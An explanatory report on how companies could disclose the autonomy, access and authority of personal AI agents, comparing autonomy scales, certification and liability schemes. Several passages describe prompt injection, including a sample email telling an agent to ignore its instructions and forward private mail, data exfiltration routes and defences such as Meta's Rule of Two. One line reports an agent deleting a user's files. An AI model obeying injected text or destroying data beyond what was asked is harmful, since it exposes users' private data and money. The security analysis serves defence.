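# What consumers and regulators should be told about how autonomous a product is

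## What an autonomous consumer feature is and who needs to know about it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or an email account. A personal AI agent is one that a company offers to an individual to act on that person's behalf across accounts and services. It might read the person's mail, move an appointment, fill in a returns form or pay for a delivery. Its autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person directing or approving each step. Products vary widely in autonomy, and words like "assistant" and "proactive" do little to tell them apart. Buyers give an agent private information and some power to act, so what the company discloses beforehand matters to them and to regulators.

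Until 2026 few consumers had to think about this. That March the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that businesses were using agents mainly for bounded jobs such as processing refunds. The early shopping agents available to the public took only simple actions, which the user confirmed. By 2 December OpenAI had opened Dots, its always-on agents, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presented this as a move against Meta's rival agent.

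### How an agent works

One example is a hypothetical inbox-and-shopping assistant. It reads everything in its user's inbox and drafts replies, which it sends only after the user approves them. It also buys things with the user's saved card, and needs the user's approval only for items that cost £50 or more.

The user sets a goal, such as reordering the printer ink she bought in spring. The product's language model generates a plan to find the old receipt, identify the cartridge, find a shop that stocks it and order it. The model then generates a request to use a tool, here an inbox search. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and returns the result as text, from which the model generates the next request. The usual shop has none left, so the model searches elsewhere and finds the cartridge for £32. That is under £50, so the assistant places the order. An hour later the seller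 emails to ask whether a compatible brand would do. The assistant drafts a reply and stops, because it may not send mail without approval. Once the user agrees, the loop resumes, and it ends when a confirmation arrives.

Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes the same cycle of planning, acting, observing and adjusting, and divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The "harness" is the set of instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Tools are the services it can use, and the environment is where it runs, including the files and websites it can reach. A company can change any of the four without changing the others, so two products built on the same model may behave quite differently in a customer's inbox.

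The halt before sending is an approval step, where the agent must stop until the user agrees. Software outside the model can enforce such a step every time. Agents also stop when the model itself generates a question, and those stops are far less predictable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined both kinds of stop in a sample of 500,000 completed turns of work by its programming agent, Claude Code. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Vague requests accounted for 13%, and approval before an action for only 11%. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. So a company can guarantee that its agent asks before it sends if software enforces that step,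 but it can only say that the agent tends to ask when it is unsure.

### Chatbots, mail filters and hidden staff

Given the same request about ink, a chatbot might name the right cartridge and suggest a shop, but the user would still have to place the order. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the DRCF, the forum where four UK regulators coordinate their work on digital markets, treats a system as an agent if it uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting to complete a task of several steps. Under this definition, being able to search the web or look through a mailbox does not by itself make a chatbot an agent.

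Fixed automation is a harder comparison because it does act. A mail filter that moves every message from one shop into a folder can run for years without anyone approving anything, and in that narrow sense it is more independent than the inbox-and-shopping assistant. But its owner made the decision when writing the rule, and the filter applies that decision to every message. *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert) describes a symposium where speakers placed such systems on a spectrum, with the thermostat near one end and the self-driving car near the other. The practical difference for a buyer is that she can predict what the filter will do by reading its rule, but can't predict what the assistant will do from its settings.

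Some sellers have passed off human work as AI. An "AI assistant" for email, for example, could have office staff writing its replies. The customer may not notice, because she gets a decent draft either way, so good results are weak evidence that a product works by itself. But strangers are reading her mail, and the seller's claim about autonomy is false even if every reply is excellent.

### Autonomy, capability, access and authority

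Descriptions of agents tend to conflate four properties. Small changes to the invented assistant show that each can vary without the others.

| Property | Meaning | In the invented assistant | A change to this property alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well a system can perform a task, whatever freedom it has | It usually picks the right item and drafts a usable reply | A better model drafts replies that need fewer corrections, and still waits for approval |
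| Access | The data and accounts an agent can read | The whole inbox | The user connects a calendar that the assistant can read but not edit |
| Authority | The actions an agent may take | Sending mail and buying things | The company adds the power to cancel subscriptions, with approval each time |
| Autonomy | How far it decides and acts without a person directing or approving each step | Replies wait for approval; purchases under £50 do not | The user switches off approval for replies, and the assistant sends the same kind of mail without a pause |

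The £50 rule shows the difference between authority and autonomy. The assistant has authority to buy at any price, but it can buy on its own only below £50.

Researchers distinguish autonomy from capability in slightly different ways. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have a lot if it runs in the background all day without supervision. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare a capable agent to an employee who could do a job unaided but still needs sign-off. They grade each system separately on what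 it can do and what the organisation allows it to do. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also adopts the distinction, but finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A buyer can't tell from those scores whether a product asks for approval before making a payment.

These frameworks pay less attention to the difference between access (what a product can see) and authority (what it can do without approval), which is important in consumer products. Anthropic notes that its own apps let a user allow Claude to read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. In OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the user likewise chooses which apps to connect and separately defines what the agent can do on its own. An agent that remembers past interactions also accumulates access, since it may retain what it read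 last month. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* describes a single memory spanning messages, documents and other tools as a concentration of risk.

The four are separate settings, but they affect one another. According to Zheng and colleagues, capability limits how much autonomy an organisation can reasonably allow. An assistant without access to old receipts will be worse at reordering ink, however good its model.

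Users also change how autonomous a product is. Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, but Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so many of them seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that capability was not the only cause. The data come from one company's tool, whose users mostly write software, and someone ordering ink on a phone may well watch less closely. Even so, a product can be much more autonomous six months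 after someone buys it, even if the company hasn't changed its code.

Access and authority are most dangerous together because of prompt injection, a security flaw that nobody has fixed. In prompt injection, an agent mistakes text placed in a web page, email or file for an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an email telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the email's contents as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Programmers learned to prevent a similar problem in databases by keeping the two separate. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, doubts that language models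 will ever have an equally complete fix. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models over 41,824 attack runs and found that a substantial fraction of attacks succeeded and that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust. Anybody can put text in front of the invented assistant by sending an email. Its approval step would catch a forwarded message if the user read the draft carefully, but nothing would catch a £49 purchase. David C recommends designing systems so that a model processing an outsider's text has no more power than that outsider. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from reading a shop's receipt and then directly placing an order, which is much of what it is for.

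### What a consumer decides and what a regulator decides

A consumer has to decide whether to buy the product, which accounts to connect and which actions to permit. Before she buys the invented assistant, she needs to know that it spends money by itself. Before she connects her inbox, she needs to know that it will read everything there, including messages from her bank and her doctor. Before she sets permissions, she needs to know that the £50 limit applies to each item and that there is no overall cap, so the assistant could place a dozen orders at £45, costing her £540, without asking her. All of this information concerns her own accounts, and it is useful only if she gets it before she chooses.

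The timing of disclosure matters more with an agent than with an ordinary online shop. The DRCF describes the "bundling" of actions, in which a shopping agent might gather personal data, compare products, accept terms, pay and pass data to a courier almost at once, without the user experiencing any of these as a separate decision. Each page of a shop's own checkout gives the user a chance to notice something and turn back, but with an agent the last chance may be when she grants permission.

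A regulator decides whether to investigate a product, restrict it or write rules for a whole class of products, so knowing how one account behaves is of limited use. Suppose the assistant orders the wrong thing once in a thousand purchases. Most buyers could tolerate that, but across a million purchases it would leave a thousand people with the wrong goods. The regulator would want to know who they were, whether they got their money back and whether the errors favoured particular sellers. It would also want to know how many users turn approval off, and whether software enforces the approval step or the model is only instructed to wait, a difference buyers can't see from the wording on the box.

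Different authorities also need different facts about the same product. The DRCF imagines a retailer's assistant that recommends products, places orders and issues refunds. The data protection regulator might ask whether it makes significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, and the financial regulator whether it recommends store credit or insurance. The CMA could look at whether it obstructs refunds. Ofcom, the communications regulator, might ask whether it searches more than one website, which wouldn't matter to shoppers but could make it a search service under the UK's online safety law. Regulators also need to know how autonomous the product is. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that systems that only follow a predefined workflow may need minimal oversight, while those that act independently may need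 rigorous safety checks and monitoring. A regulator that can't tell them apart risks burdening the first kind needlessly or leaving the second unchecked.

Regulators also act on behalf of people who did not choose the product. A friend who writes about an illness to someone who uses an assistant has not agreed to let the assistant read the letter, and a notice to the buyer will not reach that friend.

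Consumers and regulators need separate documents. Error counts and activity logs would make it harder for buyers to find the few facts they can use, and publishing some of what a regulator should see, such as the injection attacks that still succeed, would help criminals. The two documents still have to agree. If a company promises that its assistant never sends mail without approval, but its logs show that it sometimes has, only a regulator with access to the logs can discover this.

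## Scales that rank products by autonomy

A single grade for autonomy would be about the shortest disclosure a company could make, and buyers could use some guidance. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, which found that some people using agents misunderstood when they needed to take over, and that others hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go. Engineers have had scales for rating autonomy since the 1970s. But the scales measure different things, so a grade means little until the buyer knows which scale it comes from.

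### From undersea vehicles to cars

The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how a person and a computer could share control of a remote-controlled undersea vehicle's arms and sensors while searching for and recovering objects. The scale's ten levels run from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the human. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, and by level 4 it has narrowed them to one suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it in time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards.

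The scale therefore measures who chooses and who acts, except near the top, where it mainly measures what the human finds out. The step from 5 to 6 still matters in consumer products. A product that waits for approval before sending an email is very different from one that sends it after ten minutes unless somebody stops it, yet a seller could describe both as giving the user the final say.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, the invented inbox-and-shopping assistant is highly automated when it gathers information, because it reads the whole inbox unprompted, but much less so when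 it sends a reply. They also pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it. The assistant's user writes fewer emails but has to check drafts.

Levels soon became part of official guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists them from high to low. The most familiar set today is J3016, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which has six levels of driving automation:

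- **Level 0, no driving automation:** the driver does everything.
- **Level 1, driver assistance:** a single automated system helps the driver.
- **Level 2, partial automation:** several automated functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged.
- **Level 3, conditional automation:** the vehicle handles all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over.
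- **Level 4, high automation:** the vehicle handles all the driving under specific conditions and needs no driver to intervene.
- **Level 5, full automation:** the vehicle does the same under all conditions.

Up to level 4, the driving automation levels differ in how the person and the vehicle divide the driving. Levels 4 and 5 divide it the same way, but level 5 covers a wider range of conditions, so a level 4 taxi confined to one city is as independent there as a level 5 car would be. The bigger difficulty in applying the scale to AI agents is that every car on it has the same job, whereas a personal agent might answer a landlord and buy printer ink on the same day.

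### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by what it leaves its user to do. To show that developers can choose the level, they imagine an agent with the same model, tools and request at every level, and change only the user's role. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level and user's role | How the agent handles the request | Controls the product must have | Examples, June 2025 |
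|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers code completions | The user manages the plan, and invokes the agent or approves its actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2, collaborator | They agree a plan and split the work. The user can rewrite the agent's output or take over at any point | A way to pass control back and forth, and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
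| 3, consultant | The agent does most of the planning and the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4, approver | The agent shows its plan without inviting comment and picks its own data. It stops for a login, a failure or a sign-off | Approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust | Devin, Manus |
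| 5, observer | The agent produces the finished report alone. The user can read its activity log | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is easiest to see when the report is nearly ready. A level 3 agent might ask the user what she wants the report to contain. A level 4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it. Both wait for her answer, but she has much more influence over the level 3 agent.

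At level 5, the user can shut the agent down but cannot give it input or change its course. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as an agent in a sealed test environment or a task so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for jobs with many small decisions, where a mistake does little harm.

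### The UK regulators' spectrum

The DRCF cites this work in its March 2026 paper, but its five levels describe the system rather than the user. A "tool" does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document, and has no initiative, memory or power to act outside the conversation. An "assistant" can plan a few steps, use approved tools such as a calendar and propose what to do next, but the user has to carry out the plan. An "operator" handles a bounded job from start to finish once the user authorises it. It might submit an expense claim, deal with routine exceptions and report back. A "collaborator" can start and coordinate work without constant prompting, within guardrails, and needs human approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps with a budget limit and a kill switch.

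The DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and called the top two levels largely theoretical. OpenAI has since opened its always-on agents to ordinary subscribers, and products of that kind look closer to the collaborator level.

This spectrum measures several things at once. The DRCF presents it as a scale of autonomy and "sophistication", and says that products need more initiative, memory, tool use and coordination to move up it. Most of those are at least partly capabilities. A simple program that deleted old files every night without asking would have no obvious place on the spectrum. It would act outside the conversation, which a tool cannot do, but it would do none of the planning that distinguishes an assistant.

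The two scales are easy to confuse because they use some of the same names for different levels. For Feng and colleagues, "operator" is the lowest level, because the user operates the agent. In the UK version it is the middle level, because the agent operates by itself. "Collaborator" is second from the bottom on one scale and second from the top on the other. A buyer would learn almost nothing from an advertisement for a "collaborator-level" agent unless it named the scale.

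The DRCF says its paper is not a statement of policy, and no company has to use the spectrum. In *DRCF*, a briefing on the paper, the law firm Ashurst nevertheless expects classifying systems this way to become a basic step in governance and risk assessment, because the regulatory implications grow with the level of autonomy.

### Grading the invented assistant

The invented assistant's two functions, mail and purchases, get different grades on both scales, and some changes to the settings move them.

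| Function and setting | Feng and colleagues | UK spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, each waiting for approval | 2, collaborator | Assistant |
| Replies, approval switched off | 4, approver | Operator |
| Purchases, approval from £50 | 4, approver | Operator |
| Purchases, approval for every item | 4, approver | Assistant |
| Purchases, approval from £5,000 | 4, approver | Operator |
| Purchases, approval from £50, orders started unasked | 4, approver | Collaborator |

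Replies belong at level 2 because the user can rewrite a draft before sending it. Although she approves each reply, level 4 doesn't fit because the agent contacts an "approver" in this scheme only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off. If the app offered only "send" and "discard" buttons, level 4 would be the better answer. A small change to the screen can therefore change the grade, even if the model and its permissions stay the same.

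Purchases are at level 4 because that level is defined by conditions the user can adjust, such as the £50 rule. Even a £32 order, which nobody approves, is below level 5 because the user can still change the limit or call off the search, and level 5 allows neither. On the UK spectrum the assistant is an operator here, because the user asked for ink and it completed the task despite finding the ink out of stock. If it began to order ink whenever it judged that she was running low, it would be closer to a collaborator.

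Switching off approval for replies moves the mail function up two levels on one scale and one on the other. Requiring approval for every item lowers purchases to "assistant" in the UK version but leaves them at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user still only accepts or rejects the agent's choice. Raising the spending limit from £50 to £5,000 changes neither grade, although a single mistake could cost a hundred times as much.

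Another grader could reasonably rate several of these rows one level higher or lower, because neither scale has detailed rules for consumer products. That would be a problem if competing companies graded their own products.

### Who would certify a grade

Feng and colleagues propose that third parties issue "autonomy certificates". The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The agent's metadata would include the certificate, where other developers and agents could read it.

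To get a certificate, a developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case" arguing that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run its own tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Changing the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it, although minor updates might be approved faster. For a consumer product that changes every few weeks, even the faster route could be a lot of work.

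In a proposed test called an "assisted evaluation", a standby user, either a person or another AI system, helps the agent when needed. The tester sets a pass mark for a group of tasks and first runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is level 5. If it fails, the user approves and rejects actions, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, the user also gives the kind of advice a level 3 user would, and so on down the scale. The agent's level is the one with the least user involvement at which it passes. Since a level 1 result takes five rounds, a tester can save money by starting at the level she expects and then trying more or less help.

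This should work when software enforces the approval step. Without anyone to approve them, the invented assistant's replies would never be sent, the task would fail and the tester could rule out level 5. The test works less well for an agent that acts alone and makes mistakes. Suppose a rival product orders ink without ever asking and buys the wrong cartridge half the time. It would fail the first round, and the tester would add help until it passed. The product could end up with a low autonomy grade even though it never stops for approval when left alone. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, so the grade partly reflects capability, which it was supposed to exclude. A tester could correct for this by also recording what the agent did in the first round before it failed.

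### What one number leaves out

The main weakness of a single grade, as the £5,000 limit shows, is that two products at the same level can pose very different risks. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this by grading four properties from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapt their autonomy scale from the SAE levels. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

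| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy grade, but AlphaGo can only affect a game, while Claude can operate a web browser. A label showing only the autonomy grade would omit this difference.

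The profile also has a gap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by the agent's impact and its environment (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). An agent that only observes scores 0 in every environment. A product that read someone's entire inbox, including letters from her doctor, and changed nothing would therefore score 0, though the reading may be what she objects to. Online shopping also fits the three environments poorly, because an order isn't simulated, doesn't need a person to carry it out for the agent, and doesn't require the agent to touch anything physical.

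*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) covers access directly. It keeps the five user roles and adds twelve risk dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3, including the agent's authority to act, whether anyone can undo its actions, how sensitive its data is and how that data could get out. A 3 on any dimension, or level 5 autonomy, puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger.

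The invented assistant would reach the top tier because it can complete transactions, and probably also because it reads medical and financial mail. It would stay there even if its user insisted on approving every purchase. That caution makes sense for ARC's intended users, organisations assessing agents they have built themselves. It would be less helpful to shoppers, because almost every agent with access to an inbox and a payment card would have the same label, which would not help them choose between two such agents.

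A narrow grade can also be easier to interpret. If level 4 refers only to the user's role, a buyer who knows the scale can tell how often the agent will involve her. If the grade also covers data, money and memory, she can't tell which of them raised it. A company could state what the agent reads and what it can spend separately from the autonomy grade, and leave the twelve-part score to specialists.

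### Grading functions instead of products

A single grade for a whole product can mislead. The assistant, for example, is at level 2 for mail and level 4 for purchases, and an average of 3 would describe neither. Grading each function separately solves this for a product with two functions. It is harder for a general agent that can use any website, because nobody can list everything it might do.

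A company could instead publish a range, such as "Levels 2 to 4". That would be accurate for the assistant as sold, but the buyer wouldn't know at which level it spends her money. Stating only the maximum, as a certificate would, suits a regulator who wants to know the worst case, but it would exaggerate the autonomy of a product whose owner never changes the cautious default settings.

A reasonable compromise is to grade the few actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending, buying and deleting, at both the default setting and the most permissive one. For the assistant, sending would be "2, or up to 4 if you turn off approval", and buying would be 4 at both settings. These grades would still need updating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools, added memory or release to a much larger public can change an agent's profile, and they see a case for reappraising each deployment regularly.

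Even a grade for each function doesn't show how long a permission lasts. In April, the DRCF (2026) published firms' views on agentic AI, gathered through a call for input and meetings. One concern was that agents keep working after the first prompt, so what the user authorised becomes less clear over time. Firms pointed to "intent-expiry" as a remedy. For example, a search for a mortgage would end once the user had one. Two agents at level 4 could differ greatly in how long they act, if one stopped when the ink arrived and the other kept buying ink for years.

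### A high level as a boast or a liability

Scales that climb towards full autonomy look like marks out of five, and marketers may read them that way. Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy does not simply make a better agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is tightly contained, aligned and limited in what it can do. A buyer will see neither warning on a product page. Naming levels after the user's role might help a little. A buyer who reads "You are the observer" learns that she has given up control, whereas "autonomous actor" could be used as advertising copy.

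Sellers would have a stronger reason for restraint if a high grade cost them money. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, uses five levels of autonomy to help decide who is liable, meaning who must compensate people for harm. It grades agents on three criteria: how broad their tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and what outside tools and environments they can reach. The scheme is inspired by the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which shields the person in charge of a self-driving car from criminal liability for the way it drives itself. As a rule of thumb, users would be liable for harm from agents at levels 1 to 3, where they are more clearly in charge, and liability would shift towards developers at levels 4 and 5. Level 5 might justify strict liability, under which a company pays whether or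 not it was careless.

Interface expects such a rule to steer developers towards products with explicit control points, such as approval for payments. The rule could also lead developers to add approval steps mainly to lower the grade. If an extra pop-up moved an agent from level 4 to level 3 and meant that the user had to pay instead of the seller, the seller would benefit even if everyone tapped "yes" without reading. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4. Any legal scale would therefore have to consider whether users can exercise real control, which a count of approval screens would not show.

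Interface also worries that users who know the developer will pay may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so its brief would leave neither users nor developers entirely free of liability. Interface concedes that measuring an agent's level remains an open research problem, and that the British law offered little evidence either way, because self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on the country's roads when the brief came out.

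### Replacing the line between agents and other software

The firms that spoke to the DRCF opposed a yes-or-no test of whether a product is an agent, which regulators could use instead of grades. They want regulators to look at what a system does and how much autonomy it has, and then set duties that fit the risk in that context. Duties might differ between consumer and business products, or between financial agents and general office software.

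Companies are right that the line between agents and other products is hard to draw, though they also have an obvious interest in avoiding a label that brings new obligations. *Defining AI Agents* finds no accepted definition of an agent, even among the leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The invented assistant might meet only Anthropic's definition when every approval step is switched on. If so, its user could make it meet both by changing a setting.

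A yes-or-no test is at least meant to give a company a definite answer about whether the rules apply. A five-level spectrum has four boundaries, and the graded example suggests that people would argue over them. Duties based on outcomes avoid some of these disputes. For example, a rule that a company must refund any purchase its agent makes outside the user's instructions would apply to the invented assistant at every setting, and nobody would have to decide whether it was an operator or a collaborator.

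## What a disclosure should say about what an agent reads and does

Autonomy grades, even when each function has its own, show a buyer only roughly how often the agent will involve her. Before she connects an account, she also needs to know what the agent reads, what it keeps and whether she can reverse what it does. A disclosure needs about nine facts to cover this, and those about access and authority can mislead her if she reads them separately.

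### The facts a user needs

The most basic thing to disclose is whether the product acts or only makes suggestions, which can be hard to tell from the screen. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents, notes that people used ChatGPT Agent through a single chat interface both to get answers and to take actions on websites. They might not anticipate which requests would have real consequences. For example, an agent told to "sort out my broadband" could list cheaper deals or sign the user up to a new contract.

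The user also needs to know what data the agent reads, and whether it reads once or continuously. OpenAI gives the example of a dot catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill, which it can do only if it keeps reading new bills. Someone who connects her inbox in March to find one receipt may not expect the agent to read a test result from her doctor in September.

The company should then list the actions the agent can take and the points where it must ask. "Manages your email" is too vague, because it could mean sorting, deleting or sending. An agent can't sensibly ask about everything. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worry that people who have to approve every small action will start approving by reflex. Any agent that people enjoy using will probably do some things unasked, and the company should name them. It should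 also state how much a single approval covers. According to *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), from the security advice site Xcelcor, a user approves a dot's login to a website once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

Many agents also run in the background. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app. A user who isn't watching can't interrupt a mistake, so she should know that the work continues and how to stop it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four agents that run autonomously. Users also need to know whether a stop button cancels an order already in progress.

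Some actions are easy to undo and others are final. A user can usually return printer ink, but she can't take back an email to her landlord. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, drew wide attention when she described an agent called OpenClaw deleting files from her Mac. Muse's purchases through Link, Stripe's payment service, come with free cover for lost or damaged items and, on eligible purchases, a return guarantee, but these protections don't help if the agent sends a bad email.

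An agent may keep what it reads. If a user turns on ChatGPT's memory feature, OpenAI may use some information from her connected Google apps, such as Gmail, to personalise the product. Training models on users' data is a separate use, and deleting a remembered item does not necessarily remove its influence from a model already trained on it. A disclosure should cover both uses and state what happens if the user does nothing. Meta lets Muse users opt out of training, which implies that it may train on the interactions of everyone who doesn't.

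The agent may also pass data or work to others. Most of the products in the Index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so text from a user's inbox may go to a company whose name isn't on the product. At the end of 2025, consumer products seem to have rarely handed whole tasks to other agents. Only six of the 30 products supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for doing this, and all six were business platforms. But if the invented inbox-and-shopping assistant asked a courier's agent to rearrange a delivery and pay any fee, the courier would have the user's address, and her £50 limit might not apply to the courier's agent.

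Finally, the user needs to know what record of the agent's activity she can see. When the agent acts unasked, that record may be her only way to discover a mistake before her card statement arrives. It should cover what the agent reads as well as what it does, because a list of purchases would not show her that the agent had opened the letter from her doctor.

### Why access and authority belong in one statement

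A permission screen that shows permissions one at a time can make each request look harmless. Reading mail lets the agent find a receipt, browsing lets it compare prices, and contacting a shop lets it place an order. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned of the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider can write, and a way to send information out. An outsider could use prompt injection to make an agent with all three collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this particular theft.

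An inbox supplies two of the ingredients, because it holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it. Users may also underestimate how many ways information can leave. Willison notes that a tool that makes web requests can pass data out, even by just loading an image. The invented assistant needs approval to forward an email, but it visits shops and fills in order forms without asking, and either could send out the user's information. "Never sends email without your approval" would be true, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that her mail was safe.

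Willison lists attacks of this kind on products from Microsoft, Google, Slack and others between 2023 and 2025, and reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He is much more sceptical of filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 different messages would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely. That is hard to do with a personal agent, since companies now sell these products largely on their ability to read mail, use the web and act.

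Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a less absolute rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

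An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. The last property is broader than Willison's, because it covers buying and deleting as well as leaking. Meta's example is an imaginary "Email-Bot", which could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending a message only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

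The invented assistant breaks this rule. It reads strangers' emails, has access to private ones and spends up to £50 on an item with nobody checking. Meta's example of a travel assistant has a similar job, but it needs confirmation for every booking or deposit and doesn't visit web addresses it has constructed itself. The invented assistant could adopt both precautions, but the user would then have to approve even small purchases, such as ink cartridges.

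Meta concedes that a user might confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule suits background work poorly, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. The rule also doesn't address an agent's ordinary mistakes. Memory may be another problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time. Each new session starts with a fresh context, but an agent that keeps notes could carry a stranger's text into it.

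A disclosure for buyers should combine the permissions in one sentence, such as "It reads your private mail and messages from strangers, and it can spend money without asking you." The settings might already list each permission, but few buyers would put them together themselves, even if they read them all. A later section examines this problem.

### What Muse, Dots and Comet tell their users

Meta's Muse, launched in the United States in September 2026, separates permissions quite finely. The user chooses which apps to connect and, for email, whether Muse may only read or also send. Muse needs further approval at the time of any purchase. Axios reports that users can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. For example, someone looking for a flat could let Muse read her email for a month without ever letting it write to a landlord.

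A separate agent called Sentinel enforces these limits. It runs on the same cloud computer as Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises whatever is about to leave. It can also block an action or refer it to the user. This looks like an attempt to solve the problem with background work that Meta identified in 2025, when it said it would research oversight agents to supplement human approval. Meta also promises an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do, and lets users tell Muse to "forget" things.

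That answers most of the nine questions, but Meta's launch page leaves some gaps. It promises a check before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase" but doesn't give a full list, so a user can't tell whether Muse would ask before deleting a file or accepting a shop's terms. The page also describes giving Muse permission to send emails, but doesn't explain whether Muse would still check before sending each one.

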